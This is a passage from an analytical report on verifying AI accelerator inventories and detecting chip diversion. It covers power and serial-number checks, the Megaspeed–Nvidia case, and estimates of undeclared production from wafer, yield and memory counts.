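This can be revealing in a case like Super Micro's, where the buyer, Company-1, allegedly bought $2.5 billion of servers. At the Earthmade price of $281,000 each, that would be about 8,900 servers. If each draws 10 kilowatts, a typical figure for a server with eight H100s, they need about 89 megawatts before cooling. At four servers to a rack, they would fill about 2,200 racks. Even if the servers cost $1 million each, there would be 2,500 of them, and they would need at least 25 megawatts.

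Few new companies have an electricity connection that large, and those that do can prove it. The auditor should ask the electricity supplier as well as the buyer, because a buyer's leases can be false, as prosecutors allege they were in this case.

Nvidia denies knowing of the alleged scheme. It told Tom's Hardware that strict compliance is a top priority, that it works with customers and the government on compliance, and that it provides no service or support for diverted systems. These statements are about general policy and what happens after a diversion. They leave open whether anyone at the company should have compared the orders with the buyer's power supply, which could have raised suspicion before delivery.

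A mismatch shows that the buyer can't be using all of its chips at the site. It doesn't show whether the rest are in storage or have been resold or diverted, because they wouldn't draw power from the site in any of these cases. An honest company may have bought chips early for a building that isn't finished, or rented space elsewhere, but it should have contracts for that building or space.

The check also misses small losses. The 100 absent servers in Malaysia would draw about 1 megawatt, or 8% of the 12.5 megawatts the full inventory needs. Power use can vary by more than that as customers start and stop jobs. The 130 chips missing from the earlier fleet of 100,000 would lower power use by only about 0.13%, too little to detect from an electricity bill.

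### Tracing a serial number back to its sale

When a chip turns up in the wrong place, an investigator who has its serial number can ask the manufacturer who bought it, ask that buyer for the next invoice, and continue until someone can't show where the chip went. Gigabyte traced servers reported in Shanghai to a Malaysian customer this way. The method is in regular use because manufacturers already keep these sales records for warranties.

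Tracing is one of the few checks that can distinguish diversion from a lawful transfer or an ordinary theft. If the last holder reported a burglary in March, gave police the serial numbers and made an insurance claim, the chip's appearance abroad in June doesn't suggest the holder sold it. If the holder has a valid export licence for the sale, there may be no violation. If the holder says the chip is still in its racks, the investigator can ask to see it.

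Suppose inspectors recorded a serial number in Malaysia in May, but a chip with the same number had been running in Shanghai since April. Unless someone made a recording error, one of the two must carry a false number. If the Shanghai chip passes attestation with the right key, the Malaysian object was probably a substitute, and the inspectors should stop trusting the rest of their count at that site.

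An investigator who has only a photograph can't run that test, and the seller could have altered the number in it. A genuine number can also mislead if the manufacturer took the chip back for repair, refurbished it and sold it to someone else. The investigator should therefore ask the manufacturer about returns as well as the original sale.

Tracing depends on somebody finding a chip, and the chips found are unlikely to be a random sample, because resellers advertise some openly and hide others. If investigators find five chips from the list of 800, they have reason to suspect the others from the same delivery, but they can't calculate how many followed the same route.

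### Stored stock, insiders and money

Seals make it quicker to recheck chips that a company really does keep in boxes. If inspectors switched on the 100 servers in the Malaysian warehouse, confirmed all 800 chips and reboxed the servers, they could close each box with a numbered seal that breaks when someone opens the box. On the next visit they could check the 100 seals in about an hour, and would need to unpack a server only if its seal was broken or had the wrong number.

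A camera can cover the time between visits. If a seal is broken, the footage may show whether a forklift hit the box or someone emptied it. Neither a seal nor a camera shows what was in the box before inspectors closed it, so if the box held a replica, sealing it unopened would only help hide the replica. Nuclear inspectors use seals and cameras together, and customs officers routinely seal cargo.

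People inside the company, such as warehouse workers and accountants, may already know when the boxes left and who paid. The US Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, to encourage such people to report what they know. The bill then went to the House. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that whistleblowers would receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected if their original information led to successful enforcement. BIS would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report.

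If the 800 chips were worth $28 million and BIS imposed a fine of twice their value, an employee could receive a reward of about $5.6 million to $17 million. That might persuade someone to risk speaking, but it also gives a dismissed employee a reason to exaggerate. The auditor should therefore ask for details that other records can confirm, such as a licence plate, a date or the name of a carrier.

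Financial records can separate storage from sale or use, which attestation can't do when chips don't respond. A company with 800 boxed chips should be paying for the warehouse and insuring its contents, with no income from renting the chips out. At $2 an hour per chip, renting out all 800 continuously for three months would bring in about $3.5 million. If the accounts show that income, the chips are running somewhere. A payment of $28 million from an unknown company would suggest a sale, though the sale might be lawful.

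However, payments don't show which goods they were for. A smuggler can describe the payment as consulting fees or send it through another firm. An honest company's rental income may also come from chips it leases from someone else. Auditors can usually examine the company's own accounts, but they need a court or a regulator to obtain records from its bank.

### Which check to do next

An auditor should usually begin with cheap checks that could end the inquiry and leave expensive ones for the gaps that remain. For a shortfall like the one in Malaysia, a sensible order would be:

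| Order | Check | Cost | What it separates well | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Match missing serial numbers to invoices, transfers and repair orders | Hours of office work | Record errors from chips that are really absent | Whether the documents are genuine |
| 2 | Ask the chips to attest, and time the replies | Low once the software is in place | Working chips in the region from replicas and distant chips | Why a chip is silent |
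| 3 | Compare purchases with power and floor space | Low | A real data centre from a buyer that couldn't run its chips | Small losses, or storage from resale |
| 4 | Check warehouse, insurance and payment records | Moderate, higher if a court has to order them | Storage from sale or use | Which chips a payment was for |
| 5 | Open the boxes, attest the chips and seal them | High | Storage from every other explanation | Where absent chips went |
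| 6 | Trace chips found elsewhere | Low for one chip, but someone has to find it | Diversion from theft and lawful sale | How many others took the same route |

Whenever an insider comes forward or a chip is found in Shanghai, the auditor should follow it up at once. If the auditor fears that the company will destroy evidence, power and customs records can come first, because the auditor may be able to get them without alerting anyone.

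An auditor shouldn't wait for the result of an easy check if no result would change her next step. Suppose 70% of honest companies with this shortfall could produce a warehouse receipt within a day, and 30% of diverting ones could forge one. A receipt would lower the probability of diversion from 24% to about 12%, and not getting one would raise it to about 42%. If the auditor would visit the warehouse at either probability, she should request the receipt without delaying the visit.

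## The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a company registered in Singapore, rents out AI computing from sites in Malaysia and Indonesia. In December 2025 Bloomberg compared the number of Nvidia chips Megaspeed had imported with the number Nvidia had found in the company's data centres. Customs records listed at least 136,000 chips and Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000, leaving a gap of about 50,000, or 37% of the imports.

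According to *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, the import total covers Megaspeed's launch in 2023 to November 2025 and comes from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records compiled by the firm Big Trade Data. The chips were worth at least $4.6 billion. More than half were Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's newest generation, but Nvidia's staff had seen only a few thousand of these in the data centres.

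An Nvidia official said that the company had also inspected separate warehouses and that the hardware had not gone to China. The official would not say whether the warehouses held enough chips to close the gap. Bloomberg therefore had a figure for chips received but only a partial count of chips on hand. If the warehouses held 50,000 chips, there was no shortfall. Epoch AI, which later used the gap in its smuggling estimate, wrote that Bloomberg's reporting "insinuates" that tens of thousands of chips are absent from the Malaysian data centres, and the evidence at the time supported little more than that suggestion.

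### How firm the gap is

The two numbers may have different cut-off dates. The import total includes a batch of Blackwell chips that arrived in November 2025. Nvidia visited several Megaspeed sites in early October, according to Newsio. An inventory from that visit would not include the November batch.

Recent deliveries can't explain the whole gap, though. The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, which carries a New York Times investigation, reports that more than $800 million of equipment with Nvidia chips went to Megaspeed in the eight months after July 2025. Megaspeed's imports cost about $33,800 per chip on average, and at that price $800 million would buy about 24,000 chips. Even if all of these were counted in the import total but arrived too late for the inventory, more than half of the gap would remain. Most of the Blackwell chips had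 also been in the region for over six months.

The conversion from servers to chips is a bigger worry. An average of $33,800 per chip looks low for a purchase that was mostly Blackwell. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over a scheme to smuggle 74 Blackwell servers worth nearly $40 million, or about $540,000 each. If anyone worked out Megaspeed's chip total from the dollar value of its imports, the assumed price would decide whether there is a gap at all:

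| Price of an eight-chip server | Chips that $4.6 billion would buy | Compared with the 86,000 catalogued |
|---|---|---|
| $281,000, from the Earthmade indictment | about 131,000 | 45,000 more |
| $403,000, from the Malaysian airport seizure | about 91,000 | 5,000 more |
| $540,000, from the Taiwanese case | about 68,000 | 18,000 fewer |

All three prices come from alleged smuggling, and a large lawful buyer probably pays less. If the customs declarations give the number of servers, the auditor needs only the number of chips in each server model, not the dollar total. The invoices would settle the chip count in either case.

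The Blackwell figures are also hard to reconcile with the totals. If more than half of the 136,000 imported chips were Blackwell, fewer than 68,000 were older models. But if Nvidia catalogued 86,000 chips and only a few thousand were Blackwell, it must have seen about 80,000 older ones. "More than half" may refer to value, or Megaspeed may have obtained older chips that the Malaysian and Indonesian records don't cover. In either case, most of the chips that Nvidia did not see in the data centres were Blackwell, which is relevant to the servers that reporters later found in Shanghai.

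Storage could plausibly explain much of the gap. Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when a Biden-era permit system for Southeast Asia was due to start (the Trump administration scrapped it). A company that hurries to buy before a deadline can easily end up with more servers than it has power for. In 2024, a US official had already found Nvidia equipment still in its packaging at one of Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres, according to a New York Times report cited in Mint's *Alice Huang used her relationship with Jensen Huang*.

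However, leaving chips in boxes is expensive. At $2 an hour per chip, a company with 50,000 idle chips would forgo more than $400 million in rent over six months. It might accept that while waiting for a building, but it should then have a construction contract and a date for the electricity connection.

Nvidia should have been able to judge how many chips Megaspeed could run. In spring 2025, four Nvidia executives told Gregory Allen, then a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that the company prevented smuggling partly by checking whether customers had enough power for the chips they bought. At 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server, 136,000 chips need about 170 megawatts before cooling, and 86,000 need about 108. If Nvidia made this check for Megaspeed, it would have known whether to expect tens of thousands of chips in storage.

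### What the companies and Malaysia said in 2025

In October 2025, the New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* gave the first public report of a US inquiry. It reported that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed had bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia products, mostly from the American branch of a Chinese company that the United States had already sanctioned for supplying China's military. Nvidia responded that its own inquiry had not identified "any reason to believe products have been diverted".

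Nvidia went further in mid-November, saying its visits had confirmed that the chips its partners had shipped to Megaspeed were "where they are supposed to be". In mid-December it said that it had identified "substantially" all of them and would visit again. If that meant 99% of 136,000 chips, about 1,400 would be unaccounted for, and if it meant 95%, 6,800 would be.

Neither is close to 50,000, so if Nvidia's December statement was accurate, most of the gap was in the warehouses or had never existed. But Nvidia published no count that anyone could check, and it had a good reason to want the matter closed, since Megaspeed was its largest customer in Southeast Asia.

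Megaspeed denied the allegations and said it followed all applicable rules, including US export controls. Malaysia's trade ministry said there was no clear evidence of violations so far and invited anyone with credible information to provide it. Neither statement included a chip count.

US officials were also asking whether Megaspeed was Chinese in practice, which could not be determined from an inventory. The licence requirement applied worldwide to companies headquartered in China, so if it covered Megaspeed, the company could have broken the rules even with every chip at its recorded location. Nvidia said that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders and operated entirely outside China. C4ADS concluded in September 2026 that the company had a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

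Megaspeed had been an overseas subsidiary of the Chinese gaming company 7Road, which may help explain how it passed Nvidia's vetting. The Business Times' *Alice Huang’s links to the chip underworld*, a Financial Times investigation, reports that Nvidia requires customers of this kind to show at least three years of corporate records. Yet Megaspeed won Nvidia's approval within four days of its creation in 2023, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. A renamed subsidiary could have met this requirement with the older company's records.

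Megaspeed rented much of its capacity to the Chinese company Alibaba. Thairath Online noted in December 2025 that US rules allowed such rentals if the chips stayed outside China. Having Chinese customers was therefore a reason to check where the chips were, but not evidence that any had been moved to China.

### What Nvidia and the US government already knew

In a joint statement on 17 November 2026, the Commerce and Justice departments disclosed that Commerce had opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024. Commerce had noticed suspicious activity while monitoring for diverted chips, according to The Free Press Journal. The investigation was therefore at least nine months old when Senator Cotton's office sent a letter in October 2025 asking Commerce to investigate the company.

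In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, a Commerce official and the Singapore police questioned Alice Huang, Megaspeed's founder and then-chair, about whether she had sent technology to China instead of Malaysia. The police were not satisfied with her answers and took her passport. HK01 later reported, though, that the police had found too little evidence that she had made false statements when buying servers.

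Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to Alice Huang, explained the decision to senators in December 2026. He said Nvidia employees had visited a Megaspeed data centre and some of the staff there didn't want them to examine its systems, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*.

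An honest cloud company might be reluctant too, because it may have promised its customers that no outsider will touch their machines. But Nvidia evidently considered the incident serious enough to give up its largest customer in the region, and it did not disclose this when it said publicly that autumn that it had no reason to suspect diversion. Anyone who knew about the ban would have trusted the public statements less.

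NextShark states that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but shipping records show that $800 million of equipment arrived afterwards. Both can be true, because server makers and distributors sell most of Nvidia's chips and may have had orders to fill. An auditor who assumed that Megaspeed received nothing after June 2025 would leave about 24,000 chips out of the book inventory.

Late in 2025, Jensen Huang and executives from Alibaba toured a data centre in Malaysia where Megaspeed's engineers were using Blackwell chips, according to a person familiar with the visit. This account is consistent with Nvidia's report of a few thousand installed chips but provides no information about the others.

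### Megaspeed orders its own count

On 12 November 2026 Megaspeed announced that it had hired an American law firm to count its chips and check its compliance with export controls. The company also said it had cooperated with inspections by BIS (Mohan 2026, *Chinese Firm Founded by Alice Huang Acquired Smuggled Nvidia Chips*).

A full census could resolve much of the case if the firm counts the chips in warehouses as well as those in racks. It should get the serial numbers from the server makers, open the boxes and use attestation to verify a sample of the chips. A count in late 2026 can't show directly what was in the warehouses a year earlier, but a chip still in Malaysia with its original serial number is unlikely to have spent the intervening months in China.

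Megaspeed is paying for the count and can probably decide whether to publish it. If the result is favourable, outsiders should give it little weight until BIS or another independent party has repeated part of the count. Silence would be hard to interpret, because lawyers often advise a company under criminal investigation to publish nothing.

Malaysia's position had changed by then. Business Today reported that Malaysian authorities were investigating a Megaspeed subsidiary over the possible diversion of chips to other countries. Singapore said on 30 October that its own inquiry was continuing.

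### The servers in Shanghai

The day after Megaspeed's announcement, Bloomberg reported, based on loan records, that restricted Nvidia chips were in a Shanghai data centre called the Yangtze River Delta Project. Chinese companies must register certain details of their financing in a database run by the central bank's credit agency, and some entries for this site gave the serial numbers of servers that a company had pledged as security.

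El Financiero's *Empresa de Alice Huang tenía chips Nvidia prohibidos en China* (2026) describes one group of 193 servers, worth 485 million yuan ($73 million), that a company called Shanghai Longjie Yaoteng pledged in January 2025. Its parent is a company that Alice Huang founded about ten years ago. She gave up her shares in 2017 to a new owner whom The Information identified as her sister. Denar's *Забранетите чипови на Nvidia завршија во Шангај* gives the makers of the servers that El Financiero leaves out. Bloomberg found more hardware in later filings. If each ordinary server holds eight chips, the main finds are:

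| Hardware | Pledged or described by | Chips | Known origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 Dell servers with H800s | Shanghai Longjie Yaoteng | 176 | Dell sold them to Aperia in Singapore |
| 52 Super Micro servers with H100s or H200s | Shanghai Longjie Yaoteng | 416 | Super Micro has not named the buyer |
| 119 Gigabyte servers, chip model not stated | Shanghai Longjie Yaoteng | up to 952 | Unknown |
| 1 Gigabyte rack of GB300s | Shanghai Shuoyao | 72 | Gigabyte shipped it to a customer in Malaysia |
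| 32 servers with H200s | Shanghai Kezhan | 256 | Unknown, because the filing has no serial numbers |

Shanghai Kezhan also described a server with GB200 chips, which are part of the Blackwell generation.

The Dell servers have the clearest history. Dell says it stopped all sales and support to Aperia in February 2025 over concerns about unauthorised diversion. Singapore arrested Aperia's chief executive that month on charges of defrauding server suppliers. He has pleaded not guilty, and Aperia denies wrongdoing. In July 2026 the Singapore police announced fraud charges against three Aperia companies for allegedly telling Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user. The police didn't identify the machines in their statement, so it is uncertain whether the charges cover these 22.

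The date of the transfer also matters, because Nvidia could sell the H800 to China until Washington restricted it in 2023. The Singapore charges concern sales from November 2023 onwards, after the restriction, but a court would still need to know when these particular servers left Singapore.

Aperia, not Megaspeed, bought the Dell servers. If they never appeared in Megaspeed's import records, finding them in Shanghai doesn't account for any of the 50,000 chips. The rest of the group of 193 was also in Shanghai by January 2025, several months before Megaspeed made most of its purchases.

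The GB300 rack is a better candidate, because it is Blackwell hardware that came through Malaysia in late 2025. Gigabyte says the rack was not meant for Shanghai and that it doesn't know how the rack got there, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Tchajwanci vystopovali čipy od Nvidie v datovém centru v Šanghaji*. Gigabyte has not publicly named its Malaysian customer. The company that pledged the rack, Shanghai Shuoyao, confirmed in November that it provides services to Megaspeed but described the relationship as "ordinary commercial cooperation". If the Malaysian customer was Megaspeed or one of its subsidiaries, inspectors could ask it where the rack went, but if it was another company, the rack belongs to that company's inventory.

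A customs record from May 2025 shows another route from Malaysia, with an $11 million shipment flown to Shanghai and addressed to Shanghai Kezhan. The paperwork listed the goods as "storage chassis", but the product code was for computing servers and each unit was priced at $264,108, roughly the price of a server with H100-generation chips. At that price, the shipment would have contained about 42 servers with some 330 chips. Megaspeed was buying heavily in Malaysia at the time, but so were other companies, and Bloomberg says it has no evidence that Megaspeed itself diverted hardware to the Shanghai site.

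In 2024 Megaspeed also showed investors a picture of the Yangtze River Delta Project and described it as its largest data centre, in a "specific area" of a country it didn't name. Megaspeed may have been running a site in Shanghai that it never declared to Nvidia, or it may have used a picture of someone else's site to raise money. The company has not answered Bloomberg's questions about the project.

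Other news outlets searched more widely. *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (Zhao, Wee and colleagues, December 2026) reported nearly 400 servers, including 28 with Blackwell chips, at three companies in Shanghai, Anhui and Inner Mongolia. Reuters found up to 764 servers and computing modules worth about $270 million, according to Mint's *Who is behind China's $270 million AI server network?*. At least some of the entries come from the same central-bank registry, so the three totals probably overlap.

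If they don't overlap at all, and every item holds eight chips and once belonged to Megaspeed, the combined total of about 1,360 items would contain roughly 10,900 chips, or about a fifth of the gap. All three assumptions favour the accusation, and the last is wrong because Aperia bought the 22 Dell servers. The 28 Blackwell servers would hold about 224 chips. If most of the missing chips are Blackwell, these servers account for less than 1% of them.

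The serial numbers show that particular machines reached China with no publicly known US approval. Diversion is by far the best explanation for those machines. Loan filings include only equipment that somebody pledged, so they don't show whether the other chips stayed in Southeast Asia. Those chips could be in a warehouse, in another company's racks or in China.

The Information gave the largest public estimate, that at least 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth about $7.5 billion, had moved to China since 2023 with Alice Huang's help. Mint's summary of the estimate lists $4.6 billion of imports through Megaspeed and another $2 billion through Speedmatrix. The $4.6 billion matches Bloomberg's total for all of Megaspeed's imports. If The Information counted all the chips Megaspeed imported as having gone to China, its estimate included about 86,000 that Nvidia says it saw in data centres outside China.

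The second figure may also include some chips twice. Speedmatrix is Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, and its $2 billion is close to the amount The New York Times attributed to a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed a year earlier. The Malaysian customs records behind the $4.6 billion may already include those purchases.

### The Entity List action

On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* quotes BIS as citing a "significant risk" that the companies could divert advanced computing products to unauthorised users. BIS chose this wording although the legal standard also covers past conduct, so it could have said that Megaspeed had already taken part in diversion. The New York Times gives a stronger account, in which the government said that Megaspeed had compromised national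 security.

The timing is also a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. BIS acted more than a year after Nvidia's ban and about two weeks after the case became front-page news. Its evidence may have been weak until then, it may have given in to political pressure, or Megaspeed may have been caught in a general pause. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had not added anyone to the list since October 2025. Democratic lawmakers have opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia influenced the department's investigation.

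Officials will review licence applications for sales to Megaspeed with a presumption of denial, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues that the listing will barely affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips. BIS omitted a footnote that extends such bans to foreign-made goods that use American technology, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan.

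BIS rejects this reading and says exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever the chip was made. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* supports BIS on the main point, because a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips worldwide. So McGuire's objection seems to matter mostly for weaker chips that fall outside that rule.

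The listing restricts what Megaspeed can receive, but doesn't require it to show anyone the chips it already has. It could also make those chips harder to count. NextShark reports that Malaysia will tell its data centres not to host or serve any of the seven companies. If data centres evict Megaspeed, tens of thousands of chips may have to move, and it would help if inspectors recorded the serial numbers first.

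The Justice Department is investigating Megaspeed for possible crimes but had not charged it when BIS acted. Megaspeed says it conducts "legitimate and lawful business" and that Alice Huang left in August 2025.

### The December 2026 hearings

Jensen Huang answered questions from House committee leaders privately on 1 December 2026 and testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee two days later. "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China," he told the senators, according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). He said he had seen the recent reports and wanted to establish the facts.

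CBS News thought Jensen Huang contradicted himself, because he also acknowledged that Megaspeed may have been smuggling chips in 2025. The two statements are compatible if the first describes what he believed then and the second what he now thinks possible. But they differ greatly from his claim in a November 2025 interview that Nvidia had found "no diversion". When Senator Elizabeth Warren asked him about that interview, he replied that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed diverted chips, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. By then Megaspeed had been on the no-sell list for five months. Huang testified that he couldn't recall when he had learned of the ban.

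Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, spoke to the House committees on 2 December. Lawmakers said afterwards that he had contradicted Huang and left them doubting Nvidia's compliance, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). The session was closed, so the public has only the lawmakers' description of it, and several of those lawmakers were already strong critics of the company.

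Senators also asked about Huang's personal relationship with Megaspeed's founder, because it overlapped with the decision to stop selling to her company. He said he didn't recall discussing the ban with her. US intelligence officials have linked her to China's security service. Beijing denies the link, and the attorney general said in November that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion. A proven link would make it more plausible that somebody wanted to divert the chips, but investigators would still have to find out which chips were missing.

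The testimony is more useful for judging what Nvidia knew than for locating chips. US rules treat awareness of a high probability of diversion as knowledge. The deliveries after June 2025 could therefore be the hardest for Nvidia to explain, because by then the government had requested its sales records and its own staff had met resistance at a Megaspeed site. If prosecutors found that chips from the later $800 million in deliveries had gone to China, they could ask who at Nvidia knew about those deliveries and why nobody stopped them. They would need evidence of an earlier warning to show that Nvidia knew about any diversion of chips that arrived before the government's request.

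## Unreported production and national totals

Megaspeed's imports appeared in customs records, so reporters could at least ask where the chips had gone. A chip that its manufacturer never declared leaves no such record. To find out whether undeclared chips exist, inspectors have to estimate how many chips the factories could have made and compare the estimate with the number declared.

### From wafers to working dies

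An accelerator begins as part of a wafer, a round slice of silicon 30 cm across. The factory prints the same circuit dozens of times on each wafer, and machines later cut the wafer into rectangles called dies. Defects ruin some of the dies, and the share that work is the yield. A packaging plant then mounts the working dies beside stacks of fast memory and tests the result. The production balance is

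**finished chips = wafers × candidate dies per wafer × yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per chip**

Candidate dies are all the complete dies on a wafer, whether or not they work. Packaging yield is the share of assembled chips that pass the final test.

Suppose a factory processed 10,000 wafers in a year, each with 60 candidate dies, which is roughly how many fit on a wafer if the dies are as large as an H100's. That makes 600,000 candidate dies. If each chip uses one die and we ignore packaging losses for now, the factory made 300,000 chips at a 50% yield or 420,000 at a 70% yield.

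A manufacturer with a yield of 70% could declare 300,000 chips, claim a yield of 50% and hide another 120,000. An honest manufacturer with a yield of 50% would seem to be hiding 120,000 chips if the inspector assumed 70%. For a design with two dies per chip, such as Nvidia's B200, the same number of dies would give half these chip totals.

A chip factory is more like a plutonium plant than a data centre, because the inspector compares its records with an estimate that has a margin of error. Last year's yield is a poor guide to this year's, since yields are usually low when a factory starts a new design and rise as engineers find the causes of defects.

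The factory tests its dies, so its logs should show the yield, but the manufacturer writes those logs and could falsify them. Inspectors could retest wafers that they pick at random during the year. Twenty wafers hold 1,200 dies. If 60% of those work, the 95% confidence interval for the yield is about 57% to 63%, or between 343,000 and 377,000 working dies for the year. This reduces the uncertainty from 120,000 dies to about 34,000, though the real margin would be wider because defects often affect a whole wafer or batch.

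Unfinished wafers can create a false gap, just as chips in transit can. If each wafer spends three months in the factory and the factory starts 10,000 a year at a steady rate, about 2,500 are unfinished on 31 December. At a 60% yield, those would become 90,000 chips. In an established factory, a similar number of wafers carried over from the previous year would offset them. A factory in its first year has no carryover, so an inspector who counted wafers started instead of wafers finished would find a false shortfall of 90,000 chips.

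### Counting memory and packages

The inspector can make a separate estimate from memory, because every accelerator of one design needs the same number of memory stacks. Suppose the design needs six, and the packaging plant received 2,100,000 stacks during the year and has 60,000 left. The plant used 2,040,000 stacks, enough for 340,000 accelerators. If between 95% and 99% of the assembled accelerators passed the final test, the plant finished between 323,000 and 337,000.

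That range is only 14,000 wide. A manufacturer that had declared 300,000 chips would now have to explain another 23,000 to 37,000. The plant's count of substrates, the small boards that hold the dies and memory, should also come to about 340,000, and if it doesn't, one of the two records is wrong.

Memory counts can't reveal dies that the plant never packaged. Retesting wafers gave an estimate of 343,000 to 377,000 working dies, and the plant used 340,000, so between 3,000 and 37,000 should be in storage. The inspector should ask to see them, because someone could package them elsewhere with other memory.

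These counts are practical only if few companies make the components. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make high-bandwidth memory, that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging used for leading accelerators, and that only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could compare the memory makers' sales with the packaging plants' receipts. A manufacturer would then need a supplier's help to hide its purchases.

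This works less well for China's own chips. Huawei announced in September 2025 that it would use memory it designed itself in its Ascend accelerators, and its main manufacturer, SMIC, makes advanced chips without extreme-ultraviolet machines. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called the 2025 figure conservative. It estimated that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else.

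SMIC also makes other products, such as phone chips, and a small error in estimating their share of capacity has a large effect on the estimated number of accelerators. At 60,000 wafers a month, 1% of a year's capacity is 7,200 wafers. With 60 candidate dies per wafer and a yield of 50%, that is 216,000 accelerator dies. An inspector who knew SMIC's total capacity exactly would still need to know which product each batch of wafers was for.

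The units in published production estimates also need checking. SemiAnalysis writes that 20,000 wafers a month could produce millions of Ascend dies a month. At 60 candidate dies per wafer, 20,000 wafers hold only 1.2 million, and some of those would be defective. "Millions a year" would fit the firm's other figures better.

### The TSMC dies that reached Huawei

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, found a die made by TSMC inside a Huawei Ascend 910B. US rules had barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei since 2020. TSMC alerted the US government and stopped supplying the customer whose design matched the die. Press reports named that customer as Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied any business relationship with Huawei. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020.

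Gregory Allen, a former CSIS researcher, wrote in March 2025 that government officials had told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them. Huawei's later 910C uses two of these dies, so 2 million would be enough for 1 million chips, or 750,000 if about 75% survived packaging, as Allen's industry sources said. The number of dies comes from unnamed officials, but a TSMC die was found in a Huawei product, which is strong evidence that Huawei obtained at least some of them.

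A production balance at TSMC would probably have shown nothing wrong, because the company made the dies openly and sold them to a customer, so its wafer, yield and shipment figures could all agree. The case was an alleged diversion of parts rather than unreported production. Even so, the resulting accelerators would not appear on the sales list of any accelerator maker outside China, because the dies left TSMC before anyone had turned them into finished chips with serial numbers.

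An inspector would have had to ask where the customer packaged its dies and what it did with the finished products. BIS adopted a version of this check in January 2025, in a rule that treats certain advanced dies as restricted unless an approved designer or packaging company provides evidence that they aren't. The packaging company's count therefore matters for export control as well as the factory's own accounts.

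### Hidden output, hidden machines and hidden factories

Baker's hypothetical scheme for an AI treaty separates three ways to make chips secretly and lists checks for each:

| Method | Checks in Baker's scheme |
|---|---|
| A declared factory reports less than it makes | Sensors on the machines or their power supply, monitoring of material purchases, continuous checks of everything that leaves the site |
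| A declared factory contains undeclared machines | Searches for machines, checks of the building against its plans, monitoring of machine purchases, checks of deliveries and shipments |
| An undeclared factory makes the chips | Satellites and other national intelligence, monitoring of suppliers' sales, inspections of suspicious sites |

A large secret output would go unnoticed only if several of these checks failed at once. Sensors on a declared machine can't detect an undeclared one in the next room, but the materials for both have to come through the gate. Baker tentatively considers the whole scheme highly reliable. He also estimates that it would be affordable, assuming inspectors can measure output without interrupting production, and warns that costs could otherwise be much higher.

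*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes registering important production sites, inspecting factories and installing cameras in them, and documenting each component's path through the supply chain. It puts the number of factories making cutting-edge AI chips at fewer than 20, which is far more manageable than the world's tens of thousands of data centres. It also suggests checking that the experts who design and make these chips, who may number only in the hundreds or thousands, have not moved to a secret project.

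Staff at a declared factory could be useful witnesses too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence alongside technical checks. One interviewee for the paper, who had worked in hardware manufacturing, said many employees would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design because it needs several approvals. Many would probably also know about a large batch absent from the sales system, but a government that controls the factory could limit involvement to a few people it selects and watches.

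A secret factory is the hardest of the three to build. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can now build a covert factory for leading AI chips because it would be too large and complex, and they expect this to hold for some years. Their argument is convincing for a country starting from nothing, but China already has a large chip industry, and SemiAnalysis reports that Huawei is building factories. Those buildings are visible in satellite images, so inspectors would need to establish what the factories make.

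The nuclear record suggests that inspectors would need outside help to find unreported production. Baker looked at four states where the IAEA investigated undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the IAEA learned of the facilities mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, the fourth, inspectors had exceptional powers after the Gulf War.

Inspectors can use suppliers' records to test a government's explanation. Syria told the IAEA that certain material was for shielding hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. Inspectors could similarly ask why a factory that supposedly makes car chips had ordered materials that only advanced packaging plants use.

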